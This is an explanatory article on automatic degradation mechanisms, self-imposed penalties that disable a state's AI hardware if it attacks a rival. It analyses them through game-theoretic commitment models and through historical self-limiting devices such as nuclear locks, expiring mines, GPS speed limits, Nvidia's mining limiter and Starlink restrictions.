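# Automatic degradation mechanisms as a commitment to limit the offensive use of AI

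## What is an automatic degradation mechanism, and why would a state want one?

An automatic degradation mechanism is hardware or software that slows, locks or disables a system by itself once an agreed condition holds. A state might build one into its own AI systems or weapons so that rivals believe its promise not to use AI to attack them. Patell and Guest (2026) proposed the idea under this name in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it acquired AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres, without waiting for an order, if the mechanism detects that the United States has launched a first strike. They define a first strike as an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A cyberattack that left the victim unable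 to hit back would count.

A government that installed this switch would lose some of its most valuable computers at the start of any war it began. Patell and Guest note that a cruder switch, neither automatic nor agreed, may already exist, because hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, have broken into American infrastructure. A state might choose to accept such a weakness because of what rivals might do if they saw one country pulling far ahead in AI.

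### Why a lead in AI could frighten rivals

The fear is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way over all others and to keep that position. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a modest lead might grow into one. A country with better AI can use it to develop the next generation, which widens the lead, and a country that starts behind may find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continues. The leader could then use its AI for weapons design, cyberattacks or influence campaigns abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leader could subdue its rivals in most contests, but their nuclear deterrents would survive. The leader would have a decisive strategic advantage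 in the full sense only under a "strategic monopoly", where those deterrents would also fail and every rival's fate would depend on the leader's will.

Whether any state could reach that position is disputed. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), say it depends on whether superintelligent AI could destroy a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They add that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

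The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can meet the nuclear condition, and gives his reasons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A disarming strike has to work the first time, without realistic rehearsal, against a defender who can deploy decoys, move forces at random and cut command systems off from outside networks. Even near-perfect missile defence would not be enough, since a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state's territory in advance. This argument is strong for weapons that people can now imagine but weaker for those they cannot, which Fearon sees little value in theorising about. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to conceive of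 without being improbable. Patell and Guest are closer to Fearon's view and think a decisive advantage would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

Their case for restraint holds despite this doubt, because rivals act on what they believe. States may start a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI can cause such a war regardless of what the technology can do. A state convinced that its enemy will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike may attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out AI race to a similar belief that whoever comes first will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Rivals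 may worry even if the leading state's government is not running a weapons programme. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Opinions vary widely on how likely preventive war is, and Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides. States might hold back because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or because cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's AI programme. Since the two front-runners are the United States and China, bombing a rival's data centres would also mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they expect the temptation to attack to be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at runaway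 speed. These arguments rely on analogy, because nobody has yet seen a state face this choice. Even so, such a war would be between nuclear powers, so even a low probability is worth some effort to reduce.

A commitment could be useful without removing the fear entirely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would expect the worst only if it were confident that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival gives each of these a one-in-two chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. It then sees a one-in-eight chance of disaster. If a commitment lowers its estimate for the third to one in five, the chance of disaster falls to one in twenty, which may be low enough to make waiting more attractive than war. The reassurance might only have to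 last until the strategic situation changes, for instance because the rival catches up.

Patell and Guest present this as a matter of American self-interest. A preventive war with a near-equal would do extreme damage even to the likely winner, and during the Cold War the United States at times arranged its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its capacity to win. A spoken promise of restraint is easy to make, and a state that has just acquired overwhelming power has less reason than ever to keep it. An automatic penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise is meant to make the promise believable, an approach that scholars of international relations call tying hands.

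### The parts of the mechanism

Any design has to specify the asset, meaning what the state stands to lose. Patell and Guest suggest AI systems themselves, weapons or financial infrastructure. The choice changes what the mechanism does. Disabling the AI that runs a campaign could weaken the attack while it is under way, whereas locking a payments network would not stop the attack but would increase what the state loses by launching it.

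The trigger is the agreed condition together with the evidence for it. A decision rule determines whether that evidence is sufficient to degrade the asset. It specifies how many sensors must agree, what level of certainty is required, and whose signature the device will accept. A false trigger occurs when error or deception causes the rule to be satisfied even though the agreed condition does not hold.

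An automatic degradation mechanism can reduce capability by destroying an asset, locking it or slowing it. Destruction is the most drastic. Locking leaves the asset intact but unusable, and can be reversible. Slowing is milder still, and Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose a way to do it inside the chip. The user of a throttled chip must either wait much longer for output of the same quality or use a weaker model to keep up the pace. They prefer throttling to full shutdown because a shutdown also stops unrelated work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Their design guards against a misbehaving AI or a malicious user. A commitment between states would place different demands on it, but their observation that detection and reduction are separable still applies. The same throttle can work with any detector, provided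 that the connection between the two is secure, so engineers could build the throttle well before diplomats agreed on what should trigger it.

The last two parts are duration and override. Patell and Guest leave the length of the penalty, and how it fades, to negotiation. They note that the heavier the penalty, the more certain the state subject to it will want to be that an adversary cannot fake the trigger. They leave open whether anyone should be able to halt the process once it has begun. A state with a decisive advantage might use such an override to escape punishment, but without one, a false trigger could be disastrous.

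### A penalty or a cap

The toy example punishes a forbidden act after it is detected. A second version caps capability when a system crosses an agreed threshold, whether or not anyone has attacked. This version comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which are proposed tamper-protected processors that would sit with an AI chip and check or enforce rules on it. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would block training a model with more than a set amount of computation unless the model passed certain safety checks. The table compares this with the data-centre switch.

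| Part | Penalty (Patell and Guest) | Cap (Aarne and Petrie) |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Military data centres | AI chips |
| Trigger | A first strike by the owner | A training run larger than the agreed limit |
| Decision rule | Unspecified, beyond "credible evidence" | The processor checks the run against rules stored on the device |
| Means | Cutting the power | Refusing the computation |
| Duration | Open to negotiation | Until the participants approve new rules |
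| Override | Left open | None for a single state; all or a large fraction of participants must sign a change |

Strictly speaking, a chip that refuses a training run withholds new capability but removes none that its owner already has. In both versions, though, the owner loses the use of its own machines under a rule it cannot waive alone. Aarne and Petrie also consider caps that the hardware would only verify. Rivals would learn of a breach but would have to respond by other means, so only enforced caps are automatic.

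The versions differ more politically than technically. A penalty would let the leading state keep its lead as long as it does not attack, whereas a cap would require it to give up part of that lead and would stop large civilian training runs as readily as military ones. Aarne and Petrie draw a similar distinction between "sovereignty guarantees", in which a state promises that its AI will not threaten the security of others, and "balance of power guarantees", which stop any state from getting too far ahead. They expect that leading states would much prefer to promise respect for sovereignty, if they could make the promise believable. Lagging states have a reason to hold out for a cap while they still have leverage, because a rival could keep its promise for years and still build up an enormous economic and technological superiority, perhaps including new weapons that no one foresaw.

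Caps on inputs such as computation or model size are comparatively feasible to implement, but they restrict capability less over time as better algorithms get more out of the same inputs. Caps on measured capability would track the danger more closely, but would need tests that a determined state could not cheat.

Patell and Guest do not count preserving a balance of power as restraint, because it would prevent a decisive advantage from arising, while restraint means having such an advantage and declining to use it. They concede that the boundary is partly a matter of definition. For example, a state that has very capable AI and verifiably locks away its military uses could be described as doing either.

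### What sets it apart from similar devices

Nuclear strategy already includes automatic punishment, usually aimed at an adversary. The Soviet Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, treats it as a credible commitment to retaliate, with little chance of an override. Automatic degradation also removes discretion, but it harms its owner instead of an adversary.

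A kill switch, in the usual sense, works only when a person triggers it. A bill from the American legislators Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a loss of control, the German broadcaster DW reports. It would also require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the means to throttle, suspend or stop them, according to TechTarget. Such powers would do little to reassure a foreign rival, because the officials who could give the order would work for the government it fears.

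Export controls on chips restrain the buyer. They set a fixed limit at the point of sale, and that limit cannot change in response to what the seller does later.

If-then commitments have a trigger but no device that acts on it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines them as promises that if a model has a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place, with development delayed if necessary. Companies carry out these commitments, or regulators enforce them. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked AI laboratories to agree on limits of this type. As *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan, safeguards would have to come before each further step in capability, and people would have to apply the rule.

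Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation to an escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets that the state forfeits if it breaks its commitment. With automatic degradation, the mechanism itself is the third party. It differs from an active shield, a weapon that stays locked until an enemy attacks, because it starts out unlocked and locks in response to its owner's aggression.

No state is known to have adopted an automatic degradation mechanism as a commitment to a rival. Ma and Forzani note that even for hardware controls on AI in general, enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. Patell and Guest place their own idea far outside current national security policy. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up sovereignty in so fundamental a way today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They sketch the idea for a situation where preventive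 war looks close enough to make drastic measures worth considering.

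## When does a self-imposed penalty make a promise believable?

Giving up a freedom can strengthen a person's position. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated this with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's limit and has no reason to accept less. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at a higher price would have gained the buyer at most $4,000, which is less than the penalty, so a seller who has seen the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

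Schelling notes that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, since lenders could not force it to repay. A state with overwhelming power would similarly struggle to make its promises believable, since no court could penalize it for breaking them. Automatic degradation is an attempt to provide that penalty.

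The weakness of Schelling's bet is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call it off. Nobody can bribe a machine, which is one reason to make the penalty automatic, although the owner may still tamper with it. Schelling also points out that a threat loses its force if the threatened party can release the threatener, whereas a promise is owed to the other party, who can safely hold the power of release. So an override need not weaken a promise of restraint if using it requires the rival's consent.

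### Why a rising state's word is weak

Two states can go to war even if each knows everything about the other's strength and aims. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) considers two states dividing a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory, while one of them grows stronger. War would destroy a fraction d of the benefits, so both would do better with a settlement. The rising state can offer generous terms now, but nobody can stop it from demanding new ones once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

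Powell shows that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the simplest case, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases once, by Δ, and both states care a great deal about the future. War follows if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where d is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If that share is a fifth, an increase of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

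By this formula, no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that destroys half or more of what is at stake. This does not rule out preventive war between nuclear powers, because the formula assumes that a later war would be as destructive as an early one, so that even the stronger state would concede something to avoid it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could win with almost no losses of its own, and the weaker state would have nothing to bargain with.

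Patell and Guest note that if rivals were merely unsure of American intentions, good evidence about those intentions would be enough to prevent war. But if the United States would later have a reason to break its promise, better information cannot solve the problem, and something has to change the country's incentives.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can back their words with costs. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war.

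Quek (2020) extends the list in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does afterwards. The examples below include two that Patell and Guest apply to restraint.

| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| State pays now | Sunk costs: mobilising troops | Reducible costs: a deposit that the state recovers if it keeps its promise |
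| State pays later | Instalment costs: maintaining a base abroad | Tied hands: a penalty for breaking the promise |

Automatic degradation ties a state's hands, because the state loses its data centres only if it strikes. Building and maintaining the mechanism also costs money, so in practice it would be a mixed signal, as Quek thinks most real signals are. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible when one action both sinks costs and ties hands, as mobilisation does. That result concerns threats rather than promises, but a rival would still be wise not to take an expensive mechanism as proof that its owner means to be bound by it.

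Leaders more often tie their hands by making public promises, which, unlike automatic penalties, rely on an audience to punish leaders who back out. Patell and Guest doubt that such promises would restrain a state with a decisive advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and other governments might no longer be able to retaliate.

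Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war with Country Z over territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. With tied hands, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 made it much more believable. Sunk and instalment costs showed the same pattern, while reducible costs helped even at the low level. The participants were ordinary citizens, not officials, and the countries were invented. If governments react to promises in a similar way, a token penalty would not make a promise more believable.

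The terms of the penalty may matter as well as its size. Schelling advises anyone making a threat to leave as little discretion as possible in carrying it out. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports consistent evidence that both elites and the public find explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones. If this also applies to promises, it favours a mechanism with exact, published conditions.

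Scholars disagree about whether states really tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid doing so because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. That argument concerns promises to fight, which could drag a state into a conflict it does not want. A promise not to strike first cannot do that, but it could leave a state without important weapons or computers in a war it believes it has to fight, so Reiter's point about flexibility still partly applies.

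### The game

Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and Powell into a game between a rival and a leading state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leader is either restrained and gains nothing by dominating the rival, or aggressive and values domination at V_D. The leader knows its own type, but the rival knows only the probability of each.

1. The leader chooses a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it uses its advantage against the rival. Choosing zero amounts to having no mechanism.
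2. The rival sees m and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

War costs each side c, domination costs the rival V_B, and both sides score zero if the leader holds back.

| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | −c | −c | −c |
| Leader dominates | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
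| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patell and Guest assume that V_B is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight now than be at the leader's mercy later. Solving the game starts with the last move. A restrained leader has nothing to gain from attacking. An aggressive leader gets V_D − m from attacking and zero from holding back, so it holds back if m is at least as large as V_D. The promise is therefore believable if the penalty at least equals the gain from domination.

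Suppose V_D = 10, m = 12, c = 5 and V_B = 50. An aggressive leader would then end up 2 points worse off by attacking than by holding back. The rival can work this out, so it waits and scores 0 instead of −5. Patell and Guest assume that the rival would treat a leader without the mechanism as aggressive and go to war, so the leader prefers to install it.

If the penalty were only 8, an aggressive leader would still gain 2 by attacking. A rival that thought the two types equally likely would expect to lose 25 by waiting but only 5 by fighting, so it would fight. A penalty that offsets most of the gain from attacking can therefore be no better than no penalty, at least when everyone knows what the gain is.

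Both types of leader install the same mechanism, a result that game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. Refusing would mean war for either type, and even an aggressive leader gets a payoff of at least zero by accepting. The rival therefore cannot tell from the mechanism which type of leader it faces, but it does not need to know, because the penalty would stop either type.

The threshold rises if an aggressive leader is afraid to leave its advantage unused. Patell and Guest assume that such a leader loses an amount r by holding back, because the rival might catch up and threaten it in turn. The penalty must then be at least V_D + r. If r is 3, the leader needs a penalty of at least 13, so 12 is no longer enough.

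In one version of this case, the mechanism does reveal the leader's type. If r is at least c and m is at least V_D + c, an aggressive leader would rather face a preventive war than accept the mechanism. In the example, r must be at least 5 and the penalty m at least 15. Refusal would then expose the leader as aggressive, but it would also cause the war that the mechanism was meant to prevent.

### Why sunk costs do not help

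Suppose the leader instead spends m at the outset, for instance by scrapping some of its weapons as a gesture. It has lost m whether or not it later attacks. An aggressive leader then compares V_D − m if it attacks with −m if it doesn't, and since m appears on both sides, it always attacks.

A gesture could still help if only a restrained leader were willing to make it, but an aggressive leader has more to gain from making it. With the same numbers, a restrained leader would sacrifice up to 5 to avoid losing 5 in a war. An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 15, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to gain 10 from domination. It would therefore accept any sacrifice that a restrained leader would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

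Reducible costs make a promise believable under the same condition, that m is at least V_D. At the last move, a state that has put assets in escrow loses them only if it attacks, so its incentives are the same as with an automatic penalty. The main difference is that the state also loses the assets if its rival starts a preventive war.

### A mechanism that might not fire

Patell and Guest's game assumes that an attack always brings the penalty. A simple extension, not in their paper, is to let q be the probability that the mechanism fires when it should. It might fail because the detector misses the attack or the owner has found a way around the mechanism. The aggressive leader now faces an expected penalty of q × m, and the condition becomes q × m ≥ V_D.

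With q = 0.8 and m = 12, the expected penalty is 9.6, which is less than the gain of 10, so the promise isn't believable. To make it believable, the state would have to raise the penalty to 12.5, or to 20 if q were 0.5. In principle, a heavier penalty can make up for an unreliable mechanism, but it also makes a false trigger more harmful.

Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of q. A government that secretly believes it can disable the mechanism will attack even if engineers consider the device sound. The rival has to judge how confident the leader is, and the leader has a strong incentive to hide any loophole. A mechanism could therefore work perfectly and still fail to prevent a war.

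### When the prize outgrows the penalty

The greatest difficulty for any self-imposed penalty is that AI might make the gains from domination enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The state fixes its penalty today, but decides whether to attack after AI has transformed its power and perhaps its economy. A penalty that looks ruinous now might be trivial by then. For example, a penalty of 12 exceeds a V_D of 10, but would hardly matter if V_D rose to 100.

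In discussing escrow, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Automatic degradation could instead put the AI systems themselves at risk, since their value would tend to rise with the advantage they confer. But a state that had subdued its rivals could take its time rebuilding its data centres, so the penalty might be only a delay of a few years.

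The choice of asset can also change how large the penalty must be. In the game, the punishment comes after the attack has succeeded. Suppose instead, again going beyond Patell and Guest, that the mechanism disables systems the attack depends on, in time to stop it. An aggressive leader then gains V_D only if the mechanism fails. With V_D = 100 and q = 0.8, the leader's expected gain is 20, and a penalty of 25 cancels it. If the attack succeeded regardless, the penalty would have to be 125.

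This is a strong reason to choose assets for their role in an attack and not only for their price. However, it depends on detecting the attack in time. A disarming strike might achieve its purpose before any detector had gathered enough evidence, and losing the data centres would then punish the attacker too late to stop the strike.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states find it harder to prove good intentions than willingness to fight. A rising state may cooperate today only because others still constrain it, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it will do once it is stronger. Growing power has the opposite effect on threats, because it makes the state more willing to fight later. A penalty that still applied after the shift in power would avoid the problem with reassurance, because the rival would not have to infer future conduct from present behaviour.

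Yoder also argues that the most prominent ways to reassure a rival make an honest state more vulnerable, which gives even well-meaning governments a reason not to use them. Automatic degradation could create the same problem. In Patell and Guest's game, a restrained leader loses nothing by having the mechanism, but a real mechanism could trigger by mistake or through an enemy's deception. A restrained leader would accept that risk only if the expected harm were smaller than the harm from the war it hoped to avoid.

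### When leaders' aims change

A government that sincerely wants restraint today may not want it once it has the advantage. Elections and appointments bring new people to power, and those already in office may come to want domination once it is possible. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They add that no official has ever held power on such a scale, so rivals may assume the worst by default.

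In the model, p is the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before the final move. The rival expects to lose p × V_B if it waits and c if it fights a preventive war, so it waits only if p ≤ c/V_B. With c = 5 and V_B = 50, the limit is one in ten. The rival tolerates more risk when it would lose more from a preventive war. If c were 25, it would accept a one-in-two chance that the leader turns aggressive.

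This bound is too pessimistic if p means the chance of any turn towards aggression. Patell and Guest derive it by assuming that the changed leader attacks despite the penalty, but their solution of the game shows that an aggressive leader does not attack when m is at least V_D. For example, if new leaders value domination at 10 and the penalty is 12, they will not attack, so the rival can safely wait even if the change is certain.

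The bound matters only where the changed leader's gain is greater than m. The rival should therefore estimate the chance that someone will come to power who wants domination enough to accept the penalty. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of an aggressive turn, but only one in four such leaders would value domination at more than 12. The chance of an attack is then one in twenty, below the limit of one in ten. Patell and Guest's wider conclusion, that a penalty chosen today may be too small to bind later decision-makers, still holds. But as with the power shift problem, the remedy is a larger penalty or one that stops the attack.

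The bound also assumes the rival is sure that the leader is restrained today. When both types of leader install the same mechanism, the rival has no reason to be sure. It must also account for the chance that the leader was aggressive all along, though this too matters only if that leader's gain exceeds the penalty.

### How much reassurance is enough

If the gain is known and the leader is certain to acquire the advantage, the penalty works only if it covers the gain. Patell and Guest concede that in this hardest case their mechanisms would probably not reassure a rival completely. But they argue that real rivals would be unsure about both the advantage and American intentions, so partial reassurance may be enough.

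In the game, we can see roughly how much a commitment must reduce the rival's fear of domination. With c = 5 and V_B = 50, the rival fights if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance of domination, so a commitment that cut the chance from one in eight to one in twenty, as in the earlier illustration, would prevent war. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the leader will obtain it. The rival would then tolerate up to a 40 per cent chance that the leader would use the advantage despite the penalty, compared with 10 per cent if it were sure that the leader would obtain the advantage.

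An imperfect mechanism also has some value when a rival is unsure how much the leader values domination. An expected penalty of 9.6 would deter a leader that values domination at 5, but not one that values it at 10. A rival that considers both possible has less to fear with the mechanism than without it, which may be enough to keep it from going to war.

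## How well have earlier self-limiting devices and rules worked?

Nobody has yet built an automatic degradation mechanism to reassure a rival, so nobody can measure how often one would activate when it should. But governments and companies have made other devices and rules that cut off a capability when some condition holds. Six of them give a rough idea of how such limits fare once people have a reason to get around them: coded locks on nuclear weapons, mines that expire, satellite-navigation receivers that stop working at high speed, graphics cards that slow down when they mine cryptocurrency, speed limits on satellite internet terminals in Ukraine, and a United Nations rule that restores sanctions on Iran.

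### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy them for every nuclear weapon that the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) applied the decision to weapons held by American as well as allied forces. According to a government document on the website The President and the Bomb, one early model took a single four-digit code, and the locks supplemented administrative controls on the weapons.

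A permissive action link (PAL) works in the opposite way to automatic degradation. It keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a code, so a fault is more likely to disable the weapon than to leave it unguarded. A guide to PALs at Columbia University says they should stop terrorists who have stolen a bomb, American officers who have gone insane, and allies with their own plans for jointly controlled weapons. It also quotes a weapons designer suggesting that a PAL should be very hard to bypass.

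There is no public record of anyone using a nuclear weapon without authority. This is limited evidence that the locks are effective, because there is also no public record of a serious attempt to break one, and little public information about how they work. People inside the system may have been a bigger problem than thieves. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set a similar unlocking code on those missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people the lock was meant to restrain disabled it by choosing the code, which took no technical skill.

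The American government wanted permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, to work because they protected its own control over the weapons. The locks did not stop the president from ordering a launch. They could reassure a rival only if someone outside the government held a code, and there is no public record of a nuclear state giving a rival such a code.

### Mines that expire

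Self-destructing mines restrain the state that owns them. Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, limits how long some anti-personnel mines may stay active. The protocol came into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

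The numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

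If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, 1,000 may still be intact after 30 days, and ten may still be able to kill after 120 days. The backup therefore has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that the first mechanism missed. It can be this reliable because a battery runs down whether or not anything else in the mine works.

*Amended Protocol II* also prohibits fitting self-deactivating mines with anti-handling devices that could keep working after the mine deactivates. These devices set off the mine if someone disturbs it. The protocol allowed a state that could not comply at once to defer the limits for up to nine years for mines it had already produced. Belarus invoked this provision in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

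No inspectors test the mines. States report annually on their own compliance, and the UN Office at Geneva's *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* has collected these reports since 2006. States also only have to design their mines to meet the failure-rate limits, and nobody counts the actual failures after a battle.

The available counts are discouraging. During the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol, American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in Iraq and Kuwait. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that clearance workers had found well over a thousand that had failed to self-destruct, although Pentagon tests had suggested that hardly any would fail. The workers covered only part of the battlefield, so the true failure rate is unknown, but even several times as many failures would have met the limit of one in ten that the protocol later set.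 Many of the surviving mines presumably had dead batteries, but clearance workers could not tell which ones, so they had to treat them all as live.

More than 150 states have gone further and joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The states that kept self-destructing mines gave up little by limiting how long they last. A scattered minefield is mostly useful for slowing an attack already under way, so it is usually no longer needed after a month, and the army can always lay another. The mines show that a state will build an irreversible limit into its own weapons, but not that it would do so with a weapon it expected to need later.

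### Receivers with a speed limit

Governments have long worried that cheap civilian satellite navigation receivers could be used to guide missiles. For many years, American export rules treated a GPS receiver as a munition if it was designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) or more. Manufacturers who wanted to sell abroad without a munitions licence programmed their receivers to stop reporting a position beyond those limits.

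This trigger is unusually simple because a receiver already calculates its speed and altitude, so it needs no extra sensor or outside judge. Export officials can examine the product before sale, and nobody has to watch it afterward.

Manufacturers applied the rule differently. The regulation described a GPS receiver that worked above the altitude limit *and* at the speed limit, but some companies programmed theirs to stop if either limit was passed. These receivers cut out on weather balloons at 18 kilometres, although a balloon drifts far too slowly to be a missile. In a commitment between states, this would be a false trigger caused by how companies applied the word "and" rather than by a faulty sensor.

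The limit has lasted for decades partly because few customers have any reason to defeat it. But a government can license unrestricted receivers for its own rockets and satellites, and a capable engineer can build a receiver without the limit. The limit also doesn't affect slower weapons. Shahed-type propeller drones, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers, cruise at around 50 metres per second, a tenth of the speed limit. The rule dates from a time when the main worry was ballistic missiles, and it has had little effect on the cheap drones that have since become a much more common way to deliver explosives.

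### Graphics cards that slowed themselves

Of the six cases, the limiter in Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate graphics cards is technically the most similar to a throttle on an AI chip. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, while games ran at full speed. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the card's software, chip and firmware would stop users from removing the limiter.

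Nvidia's first limiter on Ethereum mining with its graphics cards held for less than three weeks before the company mistakenly lifted it for some owners. In May 2021 Nvidia announced revised cards under the Lite Hash Rate label. By August, miners were getting about 70 per cent of full speed from them, and in May 2022 they reached 100 per cent. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, so the second limiter needed to hold for only 16 months, but it failed completely after about a year.

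It helped the miners that they had the cards in their own homes, could experiment for as long as they liked, and earned more money with every extra percentage point of speed. A state that wanted to escape its own mechanism would also have physical possession of the chips, along with far more money and expertise. But Nvidia could not visit its customers to inspect their cards, whereas a rival might negotiate some form of inspection.

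The episode also suggests that a mechanism's reliability, q in the earlier examples, can change over time. For the graphics cards, it began high and fell to zero within a year. If a commitment has to last five years, a rival should care less about how well the mechanism works when it is installed than about how well it would work after five years of attempts to defeat it.

### Speed limits on Starlink

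Speed limits on Starlink terminals in Ukraine began as a defence against Russia, but within months Ukrainian forces were struggling with similar limits themselves. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. By January 2026, Russian forces were fitting smuggled terminals to attack drones, which let operators steer them by live video from far away. SpaceX imposed a speed limit at the request of Ukraine's defence ministry. Lapaiev (2026), in *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use*, gives the limit as 75 kilometres per hour, while Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) describes a terminal that reboots after exceeding 90 kilometres per hour for two minutes. According to The Record, neither SpaceX nor the ministry officially disclosed the details of the emergency measures.

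The trigger worked, Lapaiev explains, because Russian drones flew faster than Ukrainian ones; it did not try to identify Russians. Such a limit is effective only while that difference in speed lasts. It also restricted Ukraine, whose Ministry of Defence said that even authorised terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. Officials treated the limit as a stopgap until they could introduce a "whitelist", under which only registered terminals would connect. In *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, the ministry called the whitelist the only technical solution.

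Russian military bloggers reported on 4 February that front-line troops had lost access to Starlink. Starlink traffic in Ukraine then settled at about 25 to 30 per cent of its earlier level, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. The whitelist probably caused most of the drop, since a speed limit would not disconnect a command post. Some of the lost traffic may have been Ukrainian, because Ukrainian soldiers complained of trouble reconnecting registered terminals.

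In October, Ukrainian officials said that terminals using Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, had stopped working on fast-moving objects. The terminals soon worked again, but only at speeds of up to 160 kilometres per hour. Two American officials and a Western one said that the order to limit Starshield had come from inside the White House, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior American official denied that the president had made such a request.

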